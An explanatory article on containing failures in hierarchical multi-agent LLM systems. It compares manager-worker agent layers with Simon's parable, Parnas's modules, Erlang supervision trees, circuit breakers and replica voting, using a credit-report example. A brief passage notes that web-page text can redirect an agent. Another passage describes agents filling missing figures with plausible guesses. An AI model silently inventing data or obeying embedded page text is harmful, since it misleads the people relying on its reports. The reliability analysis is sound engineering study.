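# Failure Isolation in Hierarchical Multi-Agent AI Systems

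## Hierarchies of agents and what it means to contain a failure

A hierarchical multi-agent AI system arranges several language-model programs, called agents, in layers. The top agent receives a task from a person, splits it and hands out the parts. Lower agents do the work and send back short summaries, which the top agent assembles into an answer. Failure isolation, or containment, means keeping the effects of a fault inside the part of the system where it arose. Layers may help because a lower agent's output normally passes through a higher one before it reaches the user, but how much they help depends largely on the kind of failure. For example, a boundary between layers that stops a crash may let a plausible wrong answer through.

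### Agents, managers and workers

An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government's industry department, describes the loop as planning, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and repeating. The software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as a web search or a file edit and feeds the results back to the model.

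At each step, a model can take into account only what is in its context, which holds its instructions, the work so far, and the results of its searches. Two agents can run on the same model with the same instructions and still behave as separate entities because each has its own context. Any isolation in such a system depends on this separation. A garbled web page or a mistake in one agent's context does not enter another's unless something carries it there.

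A manager is an agent that delegates work and combines the results, and a worker carries out a delegated part. The manager at the top is the root. Managers are also called orchestrators, supervisors, planners or lead agents, and workers are often called subagents. The pattern is much older than language models. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, cites the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, in which a manager program announces a task, collects bids from other programs and gives the job to the best bidder.

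Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a two-layer system behind the research feature of the company's Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents that search in parallel. A separate agent then adds the citations. Anthropic reports that a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. Multi-agent systems also used about fifteen times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as ordinary chats.

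Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a harness built by Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, that coordinated many thousands of agents. It ran continuously for a week, making most of the code changes to an experimental web browser. Plushcap's summary of the post, also titled *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes a root planner that delegates to subplanners and workers, which makes at least three layers. Such systems are still unusual in ordinary companies. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to each other by design, and the main exception was coding tools that start workers in parallel.

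### One task in three layers

Suppose a supplier is deciding whether to sell on credit to a food company, Arden Foods, and asks a system of seven agents for a report on it. The root agent oversees a finance manager and a market manager. The finance manager oversees a revenue worker and a debt worker, and the market manager oversees a competitor worker and a legal worker.

Work begins when the root writes a brief, or set of instructions, for each of the two managers, and each manager then briefs two workers. A worker does not normally see the supplier's original question, so its brief has to include everything it needs to know. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Its early lead agents wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip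 crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The revenue worker runs its loop, in which it finds Arden's annual accounts, opens the 180-page document, locates the right table and reports revenue of 84 million euros last year, up from 80 million the year before. The finance manager merges this with the debt worker's report and sends half a page to the root. The root merges this with the market manager's half page and writes the final answer.

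By then the figure of 84 million has crossed two boundaries, and by design neither the finance manager nor the root has had the table in its context. Anthropic describes its subagents as condensing their findings for the lead agent, which could not hold all the raw material itself. This also removes most of what a manager would need to check a figure.

### Faults, errors and failures

The terms failure, error and fault come from the engineering of dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error. That qualified wording suits language models, because people usually can't identify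 why a model swapped two digits.

Suppose the revenue worker swaps two digits and writes 48 million instead of 84 million. The fault is whatever in the model produced the swap, and the error is the wrong figure in the worker's context. The worker has not failed yet, because it may reread the table and correct itself. It fails when it sends out a report containing the wrong figure. For the finance manager, that report is an external fault that introduces an error into the manager's own context, and the sequence can start again one layer up. Avižienis and colleagues describe this chain, in which the failure of one component becomes a fault for the component that relies on it. A cascade results when the chain continues.

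Many errors never get that far. Sometimes nothing downstream needs the wrong item, or a later step overwrites it. Redundant information can also expose an error, even if nobody included it as a check. For example, the debt worker might mention that Arden's debts of 42 million equal half a year's revenue. That implies annual revenue of 84 million, not 48 million, so a manager that compares the two reports could catch the mistake.

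Faults in a worker differ in what they leave for the manager to notice:

- **Crash:** the worker stops and returns nothing.
- **Omission:** the worker finishes but leaves something out, such as a report on debts without the bank loans.
- **Late result:** the report is right but arrives after the time it was due. Anthropic's lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish, so one slow subagent could hold up the entire system.
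- **Wrong value:** the report arrives on time and in the requested format, and its content is false.

Avižienis and colleagues have close equivalents for three of these, which they call halt, timing and content failures; omission is a standard category in work on distributed systems. They also separate signaled failures, which some mechanism detects and warns about, from unsignaled ones. A crash is easy to signal because a harness can set a time limit for the report it expects. A manager can detect an omission if it has a list of what the report should contain. Neither check detects a wrong value, such as 48 in a revenue field that should contain 84.

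"Silent failure" has two meanings. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a component that delivers no output at all. Writers on AI agents tend to use "silent" in a newer sense, for the harder case of a run that fails without any signal at the moment the fault occurs. Reid and colleagues, for example, describe errors that propagate silently from agent to agent.

Three versions of the Arden task cover most of the ground:

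- **Case (a):** the revenue worker crashes halfway through the accounts and sends nothing.
- **Case (b):** the revenue worker reports 48 million instead of 84 million.
- **Case (c):** the finance manager's briefs ask for the accounts of Arden Freight, an unrelated haulage firm.

In case (c), where the company name is wrong, both finance workers do their jobs correctly. Their figures match the published accounts, so a check that would catch the 48 million would pass the Arden Freight figures. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, in which a component does what its specification asks but the specification is wrong.

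### How an error leaves the agent where it arose

Moore distinguishes three directions in which information moves through a hierarchy: top-down, bottom-up and between peers. Errors can take the same routes.

The error travels up the hierarchy in reports that leave out the surrounding context. The revenue worker's context still holds the table with the correct figure. The finance manager has a sentence giving revenue of 48 million and perhaps the previous year's 80 million. The root may receive only the statement that sales have fallen sharply, which contains no number to check. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, gives a similar hypothetical example. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units", and a purchasing agent then places rush orders for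 materials for 105,000 units.

An error moving down the hierarchy travels in a brief and reaches every agent below. According to the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, these errors are hard to stop because the agents below generally cannot see the full task. Neither finance worker has the supplier's question in its context, so neither can compare "Arden Freight" with what the supplier asked for.

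An error can also travel up the hierarchy and back down. Anthropic's lead agent reads the first results and starts more subagents if it needs more information. A root agent with the figure of 48 million in its context may well send out a second round of briefs asking why Arden's sales collapsed. A worker that receives such a brief will look for reasons and may find some, even though the figure is wrong.

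Failures can also spread sideways between agents through the memory, files and outside services they share. Anthropic recommends letting subagents save long results to a file system and pass the lead agent only a reference, because repeated copying through the lead agent loses detail. But the contents of those files then no longer pass through the lead agent. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Cursor's agents recorded decisions in shared design documents and could change code outside their assigned areas. In earlier work, Cursor had tried using an integrator agent for quality control and conflict resolution, but found that it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

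In the Arden task, the revenue worker might save its 48 million to a shared fact sheet. The competitor worker, in the other team, then uses that figure to calculate Arden's market share. The root receives a half page from each team, and both describe Arden as a smaller company than it is. Their agreement looks like confirmation, but both errors come from the same pair of swapped digits. Crashes can spread sideways too. A worker stuck in a loop may use up a search allowance that all seven agents share, stalling the others.

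Errors with a common cause are easy to mistake for errors that spread from one agent to another. If all four workers run on one model, and that model misreads a certain table layout, several reports can be wrong in the same way even though no agent passed anything to another. Boundaries between agents cannot stop these errors, because each one arises separately within an agent.

### What "contained" can mean

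There are three quite different outcomes that a builder might describe as containment.

In the best outcome, the system corrects the error and the supplier gets the right report. The system may return to an earlier state and try again, or it may use redundant information to cover for the faulty part, which Avižienis and colleagues call masking.

A second possibility is that the run stops safely and delivers no report. In the older literature, a system that fails only by halting is called fail-halt or fail-stop. If the task is a piece of writing, the supplier loses some time. If the agents have already placed half of an order, stopping is not safe by itself, because someone has to deal with the half that went through.

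The system can also deliver a degraded result and mark it as such. For example, it can deliver the report with a note that the revenue figure is missing or unconfirmed. The note matters because if the report leaves out the revenue section without saying so, the system has passed the omission on to its reader.

| | Error corrected | Run stops safely | Result degraded but marked |
|---|---|---|---|
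| (a) The revenue worker crashes | The finance manager starts a replacement, which reports 84 million | The run ends with a notice that a worker failed | The report leaves revenue out and tells the reader so |
| (b) The revenue worker reports 48 million | The finance manager has the accounts read again and restores 84 million | The finance manager finds that revenue and debt do not fit together and halts the run | The report prints the figure with a warning that it conflicts with the debt figures |
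| (c) The finance briefs name Arden Freight | The root compares company names, and both workers start again with new briefs | The root halts because half of its material concerns another company | The report covers the market only and tells the reader that the finance part is missing |

A researcher who checks only whether the final answer is right in a test will count a safe stop as a failure, although the supplier would much rather have no report than one with 48 million in it.

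Every entry in the rows for the wrong figure and the wrong company applies only once some agent or program has detected a problem. Only the crash produces its own signal, and even that can get lost at the next boundary. The finance manager has to deliver half a page on revenue and debt but has received a report on debt alone, so its model may supply a plausible revenue figure. Reid and colleagues, in their 2026 report, list this as a common communication failure, in which the sender leaves out something important and the receiver fills it in without asking. In their example, a booking agent receives a travel request with no departure airport, assumes an executive is leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the finance manager does the same with Arden's revenue, the crash has gone no further than the worker, but the root receives an invented figure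 with nothing to distinguish it from a real one.

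## The argument that layers contain failures

The idea that layers contain failures is decades older than AI agents. It draws on work from the 1960s and 1970s about why complex systems tend to have parts within parts and how programmers should divide a large program. That work supports a narrower claim than the one people now make about AI agents.

### Watches, rooms and modules

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both build watches of about 1,000 parts, and both have to put down their work whenever a customer phones. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

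Suppose there is a 1% chance that the phone rings each time either man adds a part. Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row without a call to finish a watch, and the probability of that is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but his probability of finishing each one without a call is 0.99^10, or about 0.9. Tempus also loses about 100 parts' worth of work per call, while Hora loses about five. Combining these ratios, Simon concludes that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch.

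Simon's shortcut slightly understates Hora's work, because it counts five parts per attempt when most of his attempts succeed and take ten. If every part is counted, Tempus adds about 2.3 million and Hora 1,170, a ratio of roughly 2,000, which is still a very large advantage for Hora.

But the parable is only about crashes. When a phone call makes Hora's unfinished work fall apart, he can see the damage and knows exactly which subassembly to rebuild. Simon doesn't consider what happens if Hora finishes a subassembly with a bent gear in it. Hora would presumably build it into the next unit, and that unit into the watch, without noticing the fault.

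Simon extends the parable to problem solving, where a partial result that shows "recognizable progress" takes the place of the stable subassembly. His example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by blind trial and error would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about five hundred. The whole reduction comes from the click, which confirms that one dial is right before the others are set. A worker agent's report doesn't come with this kind of confirmation that its result is correct.

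Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. He describes a building where well-insulated walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out within hours, almost independently of the other rooms. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Over that longer period, one thermometer per room is enough to track the changes, because the rooms affect each other only through their average temperatures.

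This is a mild form of isolation, since the walls slow the heat but don't stop it. A single thermometer works because one hot cubicle has a limited effect on the temperature of the room. Swapped digits don't average out like this. The finance manager's half page may contain only one revenue figure, and if that figure is wrong, the error crosses the boundary undiminished.

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program that builds an alphabetical index from lines of text. The usual way makes each processing step a module, and all the modules work directly on the stored text. If the programmers change how the text is stored, they have to change every module. In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the text and the others get it only by calling functions, such as one that returns a given character of a given word.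 A change in storage then affects only that module. Parnas called the criterion behind this division information hiding, meaning that each module conceals a design decision from the rest and its interface reveals as little as possible about its inner workings.

This arrangement contains the effects of a redesign. Parnas expected modular programs to be quicker to develop, easier to change and easier to understand, but he did not list stopping the spread of errors while a program runs. He also warned that people easily confuse the benefits of a good decomposition with those of a hierarchical structure, which requires only that the dependencies between modules run in a consistent order. The same warning applies to agents, because a chart of the root, managers and workers shows which agents depend on which, but not whether the boundaries between them are good.

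### What people claim for agents

*MiroFlow* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explicitly claims that its open-source framework for research agents isolates faults. The framework has three tiers: a control tier that runs the workflow, an agent tier that contains the agents, and a foundation tier that supplies the models and tools. If an error persists after several retries, the software sends the tier above a typed message with the kind of failure and its context. The paper says this design ensures that "faults do not cascade across components".

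These tiers differ from the layers of managers and workers in the Arden task. MiroFlow's main agent and its subagents all belong to the agent tier, so the boundaries between tiers mostly separate agents from the software around them. The design is well suited to search timeouts, because the model gets a clear notice instead of a cryptic error it might misread.

In their robustness test, Su and colleagues removed two other protective measures in turn to see what each contributed, but they did not remove fault isolation. They also compared MiroFlow with a single-agent version. On GAIA, a set of test questions for general-purpose AI assistants, the single agent scored 74.8% and the multi-agent version 71.9%. The multi-agent version did better on samples from two other benchmarks. Su and colleagues think GAIA's questions depend heavily on sequential steps, so dividing them among agents increases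 the risk of "mistake propagation across sub-agents".

The same paper says both that faults do not cascade and that mistakes may propagate. The two claims can both be true if a fault is something like a failed tool call and a mistake is a wrong answer in the right format.

Rong He (2026) argues in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* that errors in a temporary agent's context "die with it", while errors in the root agent's context are permanent. A worker's context lasts only as long as its part of the task. The root's context lasts for the whole task, and removing an item from it takes a lot of compute because the model has to process everything after that item again.

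This is true of much of what a worker sees, such as dead ends, irrelevant search results, or a garbled page that it ignored, but not of an error that the worker puts in its report. In case (b), the correct figure disappears with the revenue worker's context, while the 48 million remains in the finance manager's. Rong He's formal model allows for wrong reports, but it gives a report the same chance of error as a single raw item, however many items the report condenses.

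### Five premises

The older work and the newer claims suggest an argument that none of these sources sets out in full. A boundary contains a failure in the layer below it if:

1. the fault shows at the boundary, for example as a missing report;
2. the manager relies only on what the interface guarantees;
3. the manager can check that guarantee;
4. the system can replace the part that failed;
5. no other channel connects the parts.

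If all five hold, the manager detects the fault, discards the bad result and gets a good one, and the fault doesn't spread past the manager in the meantime. Whether they hold depends heavily on the kind of failure.

Layers mostly contain the failure when the revenue worker crashes, as in case (a). The harness's time limit reveals the missing report, and the finance manager has not yet relied on anything from the worker. A replacement can safely read the same public accounts. MiroFlow handles visible failures like this with retries and time limits, and its GAIA score fell from 71.9% to 69.0% when Su and colleagues removed the retry mechanism.

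Even after a crash, replacing the worker doesn't always contain the failure. If the worker crashed because the 180-page document was too long for its context, the replacement will probably crash too. The crashed worker may also leave a half-finished entry in a shared file. If it had already emailed Arden to ask for the accounts, the replacement may send a second email. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that interfaces for agents should distinguish between actions a system can undo and those it can't.

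In case (b), the first premise is false, because nothing at the boundary distinguishes the report from a correct one. The finance manager could start a replacement, but it has no reason to, and a replacement running on the same model might misread the same table. If the worker also saved its 48 million to a shared fact sheet, the wrong figure would remain there even after the replacement reported 84 million. Simon noticed a similar problem in human organizations, writing that the formal hierarchy exists only on paper because people also deal with each other outside the lines of authority.

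Replacing the failed part also requires knowing which part failed. Foster notes that when an agent system fails, the cause may be a series of decisions that each looked reasonable at the time. If the root learns that its account of Arden is wrong, it may be unable to tell whether the revenue worker misread the table or the finance manager miscopied the report.

Case (c) fits the argument worst. The premises describe a manager protecting itself from its workers, but here the fault is in the manager's own brief. The workers' reports pass any check based on that brief, and replacing a worker produces a second accurate report on Arden Freight. The error doesn't need a side channel, because the brief carries it to the workers.

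The root has the best chance of noticing the mismatch, since it has the supplier's question in its context. But it can do so only if the finance manager's half page gives the company's full name rather than just "Arden".

### Why a wrong report is hard to check

Cases (a) and (b) have such different outcomes because of what the interface specifies. In Parnas's index program, a request for the third character of the second word of line 40 has exactly one right answer, which the function's definition determines. A programmer can test this by storing a known line, requesting the character and comparing the result with the character stored. The module also restricts how other modules may call it, and a call that breaks these rules triggers an error-handling routine.

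The finance manager's brief, by contrast, is to find Arden's revenue last year. The brief can specify the company, the year and the currency, but not the right answer, because finding that is the worker's job. The manager can easily check that the report contains a number in euros, but it relies on that number being true.

The second and third premises are hard to satisfy together when a worker reports in ordinary language. If the interface guarantees only a number in the right format, the manager can check the guarantee but relies on much more than the format. If the interface guarantees that the number is correct, the manager relies only on the guarantee but can't check it.

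Foster makes a related distinction between protocols and contracts. A protocol specifies how to make a request, while a contract also specifies what must be true before an action and what will be true after it. A plain-English brief can describe the task in detail and still give a manager few of these conditions.

Information hiding makes the problem worse. In the index program, one module hides how it stores the text, which the other modules never need to know. But the details hidden in the Arden task include the table that the finance manager would need to notice the error.

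If the manager asked its workers for all their evidence, it would lose much of the separation between contexts, because it would have to take in the 180 pages along with anything garbled or misleading the workers came across. Foster points out that an agent interprets a web page with the same machinery it uses for its instructions, so text on the page can redirect the agent. Existing isolation mechanisms don't detect this, because no program corrupts memory or gains access it shouldn't have. A short report lowers the risk that such text reaches the manager, but it also leaves out evidence the manager could have used.

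### The end-to-end argument and leaky abstractions

Doubts about how much lower layers can guarantee are much older than AI agents. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued that a communication system needs help from the applications at its endpoints to provide many functions completely and correctly.

Saltzer and colleagues give the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network may lose or change some of the data, software on either computer may copy the file incorrectly, the memory may have a brief hardware error, or one of the computers may crash halfway through. They consider reinforcing every step with duplicate copies, time limits and retries. Even then, the program would need to check the finished copy, because an error can arise outside the steps that those measures protect. It can do this with a checksum,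 a short number calculated from the contents of a file. If the checksum of the copy on the receiving disk matches that of the original, the transfer has almost certainly worked.

Checks in the lower layers can still save time, because catching a lost piece of data immediately is faster than resending the whole file. But those checks can't establish that the copy is correct.

In the Arden task, a check on the revenue worker's report could catch the incorrect figure of 48 million early, but not a mistake the finance manager made later while writing its half page. Comparing the final report with the accounts would catch a wrong figure wherever it arose, and comparing it with the supplier's question would catch the Arden Freight error.

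Foster applies the end-to-end argument to agents and concludes that an agent is ultimately responsible for achieving its goals correctly, because it knows what those goals are. In a hierarchy, this suggests that the root should do the final check, but the root is also the agent furthest from the accounts. It also can't verify a credit report with a checksum, because two accurate summaries of the same accounts may have hardly a sentence in common.

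Joel Spolsky, a software developer, raised a different problem in his 2002 essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*. An abstraction lets a programmer use something without knowing how it works. Spolsky's law is that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree, so details of the layer below still affect the layer above. For example, TCP, the protocol that makes internet connections reliable, resends lost data, but it can't send anything through a severed cable. A programmer whose connection fails has to understand the network that TCP normally hides.

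A worker agent is a leaky abstraction too. The finance manager asks for "revenue" as if it were a single number to look up, but the accounts might cover fifteen months instead of twelve, or give one figure for Arden alone and another for the group it belongs to. These details change what the number means, and the manager won't know about them unless the worker mentions them. People notice a leak in TCP because it usually causes a delay or a broken connection, but a leak in the revenue worker's report may look like any other number.

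### Supplying part of the specification

Defenders of layers can reply that a report doesn't have to be free text. Builders can supply some of the missing specification by requiring typed outputs, attached evidence or executable tests.

MiroFlow's agents put their output into separate fields, such as the final answer, the evidence and any warnings. The answer has to meet requirements for type, unit and citation. Separate fields make omissions easier to detect, because an empty revenue field is more obvious than a paragraph that doesn't mention revenue. But a typed field would still accept a wrong number, such as 48 million instead of 84 million. When Su and colleagues removed the standard formats and related instructions, the GAIA score fell from 71.9% to 68.5%, and results varied about twice as much from run to run. These scores measure overall accuracy, though, and don't show whether errors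 stayed where they arose.

Attached evidence is more useful for case (b). Suppose the revenue worker has to give the page number and the exact line of the table along with its figure. Its claim "revenue was 48 million" becomes something like "page 112 gives revenue as 48 million", and a short program can look for that number on the page. The program won't find it, so the fault shows at the boundary without the finance manager having to read the other 179 pages. This check wouldn't catch every mistake. If the worker had copied the previous year's 80 million from the next column, the program would find that number on the page and accept it.

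Executable tests work best when the worker's output is a program. A manager that delegates a sorting function can include several unsorted lists with the correct results. The tests act as a partial specification, and anyone can run the worker's code against them. For a credit report, the tests are weaker. A program could flag any revenue change of more than 30%, which would catch a fall from 80 million to 48 million. It would also flag a genuine collapse in sales, so someone would still have to look at the accounts.

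Foster recommends enforcing important rules outside the agent, in a small piece of trusted software that blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent proposes. For instance, the supplier's software might block credit approval until the revenue figure matches a line in the accounts. This avoids relying on a model to confirm its own figure, but it only covers conditions that somebody thought to write down.

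Case (c) can get past all of these measures if the manager that wrote the wrong brief also decides what to check. Arden Freight's figures have the right type, match the attached page and may well change by a plausible amount from year to year. MiroFlow tries to prevent early misunderstandings by rewriting the user's task as a clearer goal and restoring missing constraints, such as units. That should help with vague requests, but a wrong guess at this stage could affect every agent below. For the Arden task, a required field for the company's registered name would help more, if the software compares it with the supplier's original question rather than the finance manager's brief.

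## How distributed software contains failures, and what carries over to agents

Distributed software runs on several computers that exchange messages and can fail separately. Researchers have spent about fifty years developing ways to keep one computer's failure from bringing down the rest, and builders of agent systems now borrow many of these techniques. Each technique depends on an assumption about how components fail.

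In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes how two of his coding agents each created a database change numbered 267, and the second silently overwrote the first. Database engineers call this a lost update and have been solving it since the 1970s. Meiklejohn, who spent ten years studying how independent programs coordinate, expects every multi-agent system to run into the same kinds of failure. But he calls it an open question whether the known solutions carry over to agents, since agents can hallucinate and copies of a database can't.

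### Processors that halt

The most convenient assumption is that a broken component stops. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts in response to any internal failure, before the failure's effects become visible. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* adds that other processors can detect the halt and that a set part of the halted processor's storage stays intact and readable.

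Suppose a fail-stop processor is adding up a payroll and saves the running total after every hundred employees. If it halts at employee 640, another processor detects the halt, reads the total saved at employee 600 and continues from employee 601. The second processor can rely on that total because the first would have halted before saving a wrong one.

Ordinary processors are not fail-stop, so a chip with a faulty adder keeps producing wrong sums instead of halting. Schlichting and Schneider therefore treat fail-stop behavior as something engineers have to build, and their processors achieve it only with high probability. One common method is to run two processors on the same instructions and halt both as soon as their outputs differ. This works because two healthy processors produce identical outputs from identical inputs, and a hardware fault rarely corrupts both in the same way.

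An agent that runs out of context and stops is close to fail-stop, as long as it hasn't already sent an email or written half an entry in a shared file. The revenue worker that writes 48 million instead of 84 million is far from fail-stop. A builder could imitate the paired processors by running two revenue workers and halting if their figures differ, which would turn the wrong value of case (b) into a visible stop. The comparison would have to cover particular fields rather than whole reports, and it would miss any mistake that both workers make.

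### Supervision trees

Joe Armstrong and his colleagues at Ericsson developed the programming language Erlang for telephone switches, which must keep running despite bugs in their software. Armstrong (2003) explains the design in *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory and interact only through messages, so a bug in one process can't overwrite another's data. When a process crashes, the system sends every process linked to it a message with the reason.

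Erlang programmers separate worker processes, which do the work, from supervisor processes, which start the workers, watch them and restart any that crash. Supervisors can have their own supervisors, forming a tree. This looks a lot like a hierarchy of agents, but an Erlang supervisor only has to track whether its workers are running. A manager agent also writes briefs and combines its workers' results, so a live worker that returns a wrong answer can still harm the manager.

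Armstrong advises programmers to "let it crash". Suppose a program is specified to translate the instruction "load" into 1 and "store" into 2, and it receives "jump". The specification doesn't cover this, so the program should stop with an error. Armstrong complains that many programmers treat such gaps as an opportunity for "creative guess-work".

Language models are prone to this kind of guesswork, as with the booking agent that received no departure airport and assumed head office. Even a worker instructed to return "not found" when it can't find a figure may supply a plausible number instead. The Erlang approach needs components that stop when they meet a case their specification doesn't cover, but an agent may continue without leaving any sign that it did.

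How much a supervisor restarts depends on which processes rely on each other. Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour*, the official documentation, describes three main options:

- **One for one:** the supervisor restarts only the process that crashed. This would suit the debt worker if no other agent has used its results.
- **One for all:** the supervisor stops and restarts all of its processes. This suits processes that can't work correctly without each other.
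- **Rest for one:** the supervisor restarts the crashed process and every process it started later. This would suit a competitor worker that starts after the revenue worker and builds on its figure.

The programmer chooses between these options in advance and so must already know the dependencies, but agents can create new ones during a run. For example, if the competitor worker has taken Arden's revenue from the shared fact sheet, a one-for-one restart of the revenue worker would leave the market share calculation in place.

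Supervisors also limit how often they restart a process, because a process that crashes for the same reason every time would otherwise be restarted forever. By default, an Erlang supervisor allows one restart in five seconds. If another restart is needed within that time, it terminates all of its processes and then itself. The supervisor above then either restarts it or terminates too, so a problem that a lower level can't fix moves up the hierarchy.

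These limits multiply from level to level. In the documentation's example, two levels that each allow 10 restarts can restart a crashing process 100 times before the top level gives up. The same arithmetic applies to managers that retry their workers. If each attempt includes reading Arden's 180 pages of accounts, 100 attempts would be expensive and would probably all fail the same way.

Escalation can also lead to a more modest goal. Armstrong recommends that a system that can't do its task try a simpler one, and if necessary an even simpler one, with more emphasis on preventing damage at each step. The finance manager could give up on the full accounts, take the revenue from a press release and mark it as unconfirmed.

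Supervision has a good record with the failures it was designed to handle. Ericsson's AXD301 switch contained more than 1.7 million lines of Erlang in 2003, and Armstrong reports that people considered it one of the company's most reliable products. Armstrong helped design Erlang, so he had an interest in its success, but the switch was a commercial product on a scale that few agent systems have reached.

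Restarting a process helps with software bugs because it clears the process's memory. A bug that needs an unusual combination of events may not appear on the second attempt. A new agent likewise starts without the garbled web page that confused the old one. Restarting helps much less with a mistake built into the program or the model. In his announcement of the thesis, Armstrong made a similar point about running extra copies of faulty software: "instead of one failing program we have two failing programs".

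Supervision is hard to copy into another system. In *Supervision Without Blocking*, Uwejan and Dogdu (2026) examined their own framework and three others for the programming language Rust, and cataloged 24 classes of defect. Eight had the same root cause, which is that the Rust frameworks let supervisors do several things at once to stay responsive. Events can then overlap in ways that Erlang rules out, because an Erlang supervisor handles one event at a time and finishes dealing with a crash before it handles the next message.

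In one case, someone asked a supervisor to stop a process while a report of its crash was waiting in a queue. The supervisor recorded the crash as a deliberate stop and didn't count it toward the restart limit. In another, a late report of an old process's death made the supervisor mark its healthy replacement as dead. Uwejan and Dogdu fixed this by giving every restarted process a new number, so that old reports no longer match it. They say their redesigned framework closes all 24 classes, though their evidence is their own 241 tests rather than use by other people. An agent harness that restarts workers can have the same problems if it handles several events at once.

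### Timeouts, circuit breakers and bulkheads

The system sends a supervisor a message when a crash occurs, but a failure elsewhere on a network may produce no message. Michael Nygard's *Release It!* (2007), a book on running software in production, describes several ways to stop one unresponsive service from disabling the programs that call it.

A timeout limits how long a program waits for an answer. It can't distinguish a crashed component from a slow one, so it relies on healthy components replying within a predictable time. The time an agent needs varies a lot with the task. If the revenue worker needs eleven minutes and the harness allows ten, the harness starts a replacement, and the original worker's report may arrive while the replacement is still reading. Numbering the attempts, as Uwejan and Dogdu do for processes, lets the harness recognize and discard the late report.

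A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing. It works like this:

1. While the breaker is closed, calls go through and the breaker counts failures.
2. If there are too many failures, the breaker opens, and every call fails immediately without reaching the service.
3. After a waiting period, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

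An open circuit breaker keeps the caller from wasting time on a dead service and gives the service a chance to recover. But the breaker works only if software can recognize a failed call. A search tool that returns an error trips it, but one that quickly returns five-year-old accounts does not. Even when the breaker opens correctly, the agent still lacks the information it needed. If search is unavailable, the revenue worker may give a figure from the model's training data unless the harness ends the task.

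Bulkheads are the walls that divide a ship's hull into compartments, so that one leak doesn't flood the whole ship. In software, a bulkhead divides a limited resource. Suppose an online shop has 100 connections that it uses for both payments and product reviews. If the review service hangs, requests for reviews can tie up all 100, and customers can no longer pay. Reserving 80 connections for payments prevents this.

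Agents can use bulkheads in much the same way. If each of the seven agents on the Arden task has its own search allowance, a worker stuck in a loop uses up only its own. Separate folders keep one worker from overwriting another's files. But a bulkhead divides only the resource its builder thought of. It also doesn't stop a misleading report, because workers' reports are meant to reach the manager.

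### Retrying safely

Timeouts and supervisors often trigger a retry, which can cause harm if the original attempt succeeded and only the reply was lost. Engineers deal with this by making operations idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. For example, "set the order to 500 units" is safe to repeat, whereas "add 500 units to the order" would add 1,000 units if it ran twice.

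Payments need an extra step. The program requesting a payment attaches a unique key, and the payment service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without charging the customer twice. This works only if a retry is recognizably the same request as the original.

A replacement agent may not send the same request as the crashed worker. It could word an email to Arden differently, or order 480 units instead of 500. If the key depends on the wording or the quantity, the service treats the second request as new and carries out both. The harness should therefore create the key before the worker starts and attach it to the task (for example, "the order for this job"). The service will then accept only one order, though it could be the wrong one.

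### How many copies are enough

Another approach is to run several copies of a component so that the system keeps working when some of them fail. The number of copies needed depends on what a faulty copy can do. Let f be the largest number of faulty copies the system has to tolerate.

*Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), a tutorial by Schneider, explains how many copies of a service are needed to tolerate f faulty ones in the two simplest cases. If copies are fail-stop, meaning they never deliver a wrong output, f + 1 are enough, because at least one survives and the system can use any output it gets. If faulty copies can deliver wrong values, the system needs 2f + 1 copies and takes the majority output. With three copies, for instance, two correct ones outvote a wrong one.

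Majority voting needs a component that counts the votes correctly. The copies also have to start in the same state, process the same requests in the same order, and be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same outputs. Each failure must affect only one copy. Schneider writes that physical and electrical separation ensures this for processors.

The number of copies needed to tolerate f faulty ones rises to 3f + 1 when there is no trusted voter and the copies have to reach agreement by exchanging messages. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals around a city who must agree on whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors. A component has a Byzantine fault, named after this problem, if it can behave in any way, including telling different things to different recipients.

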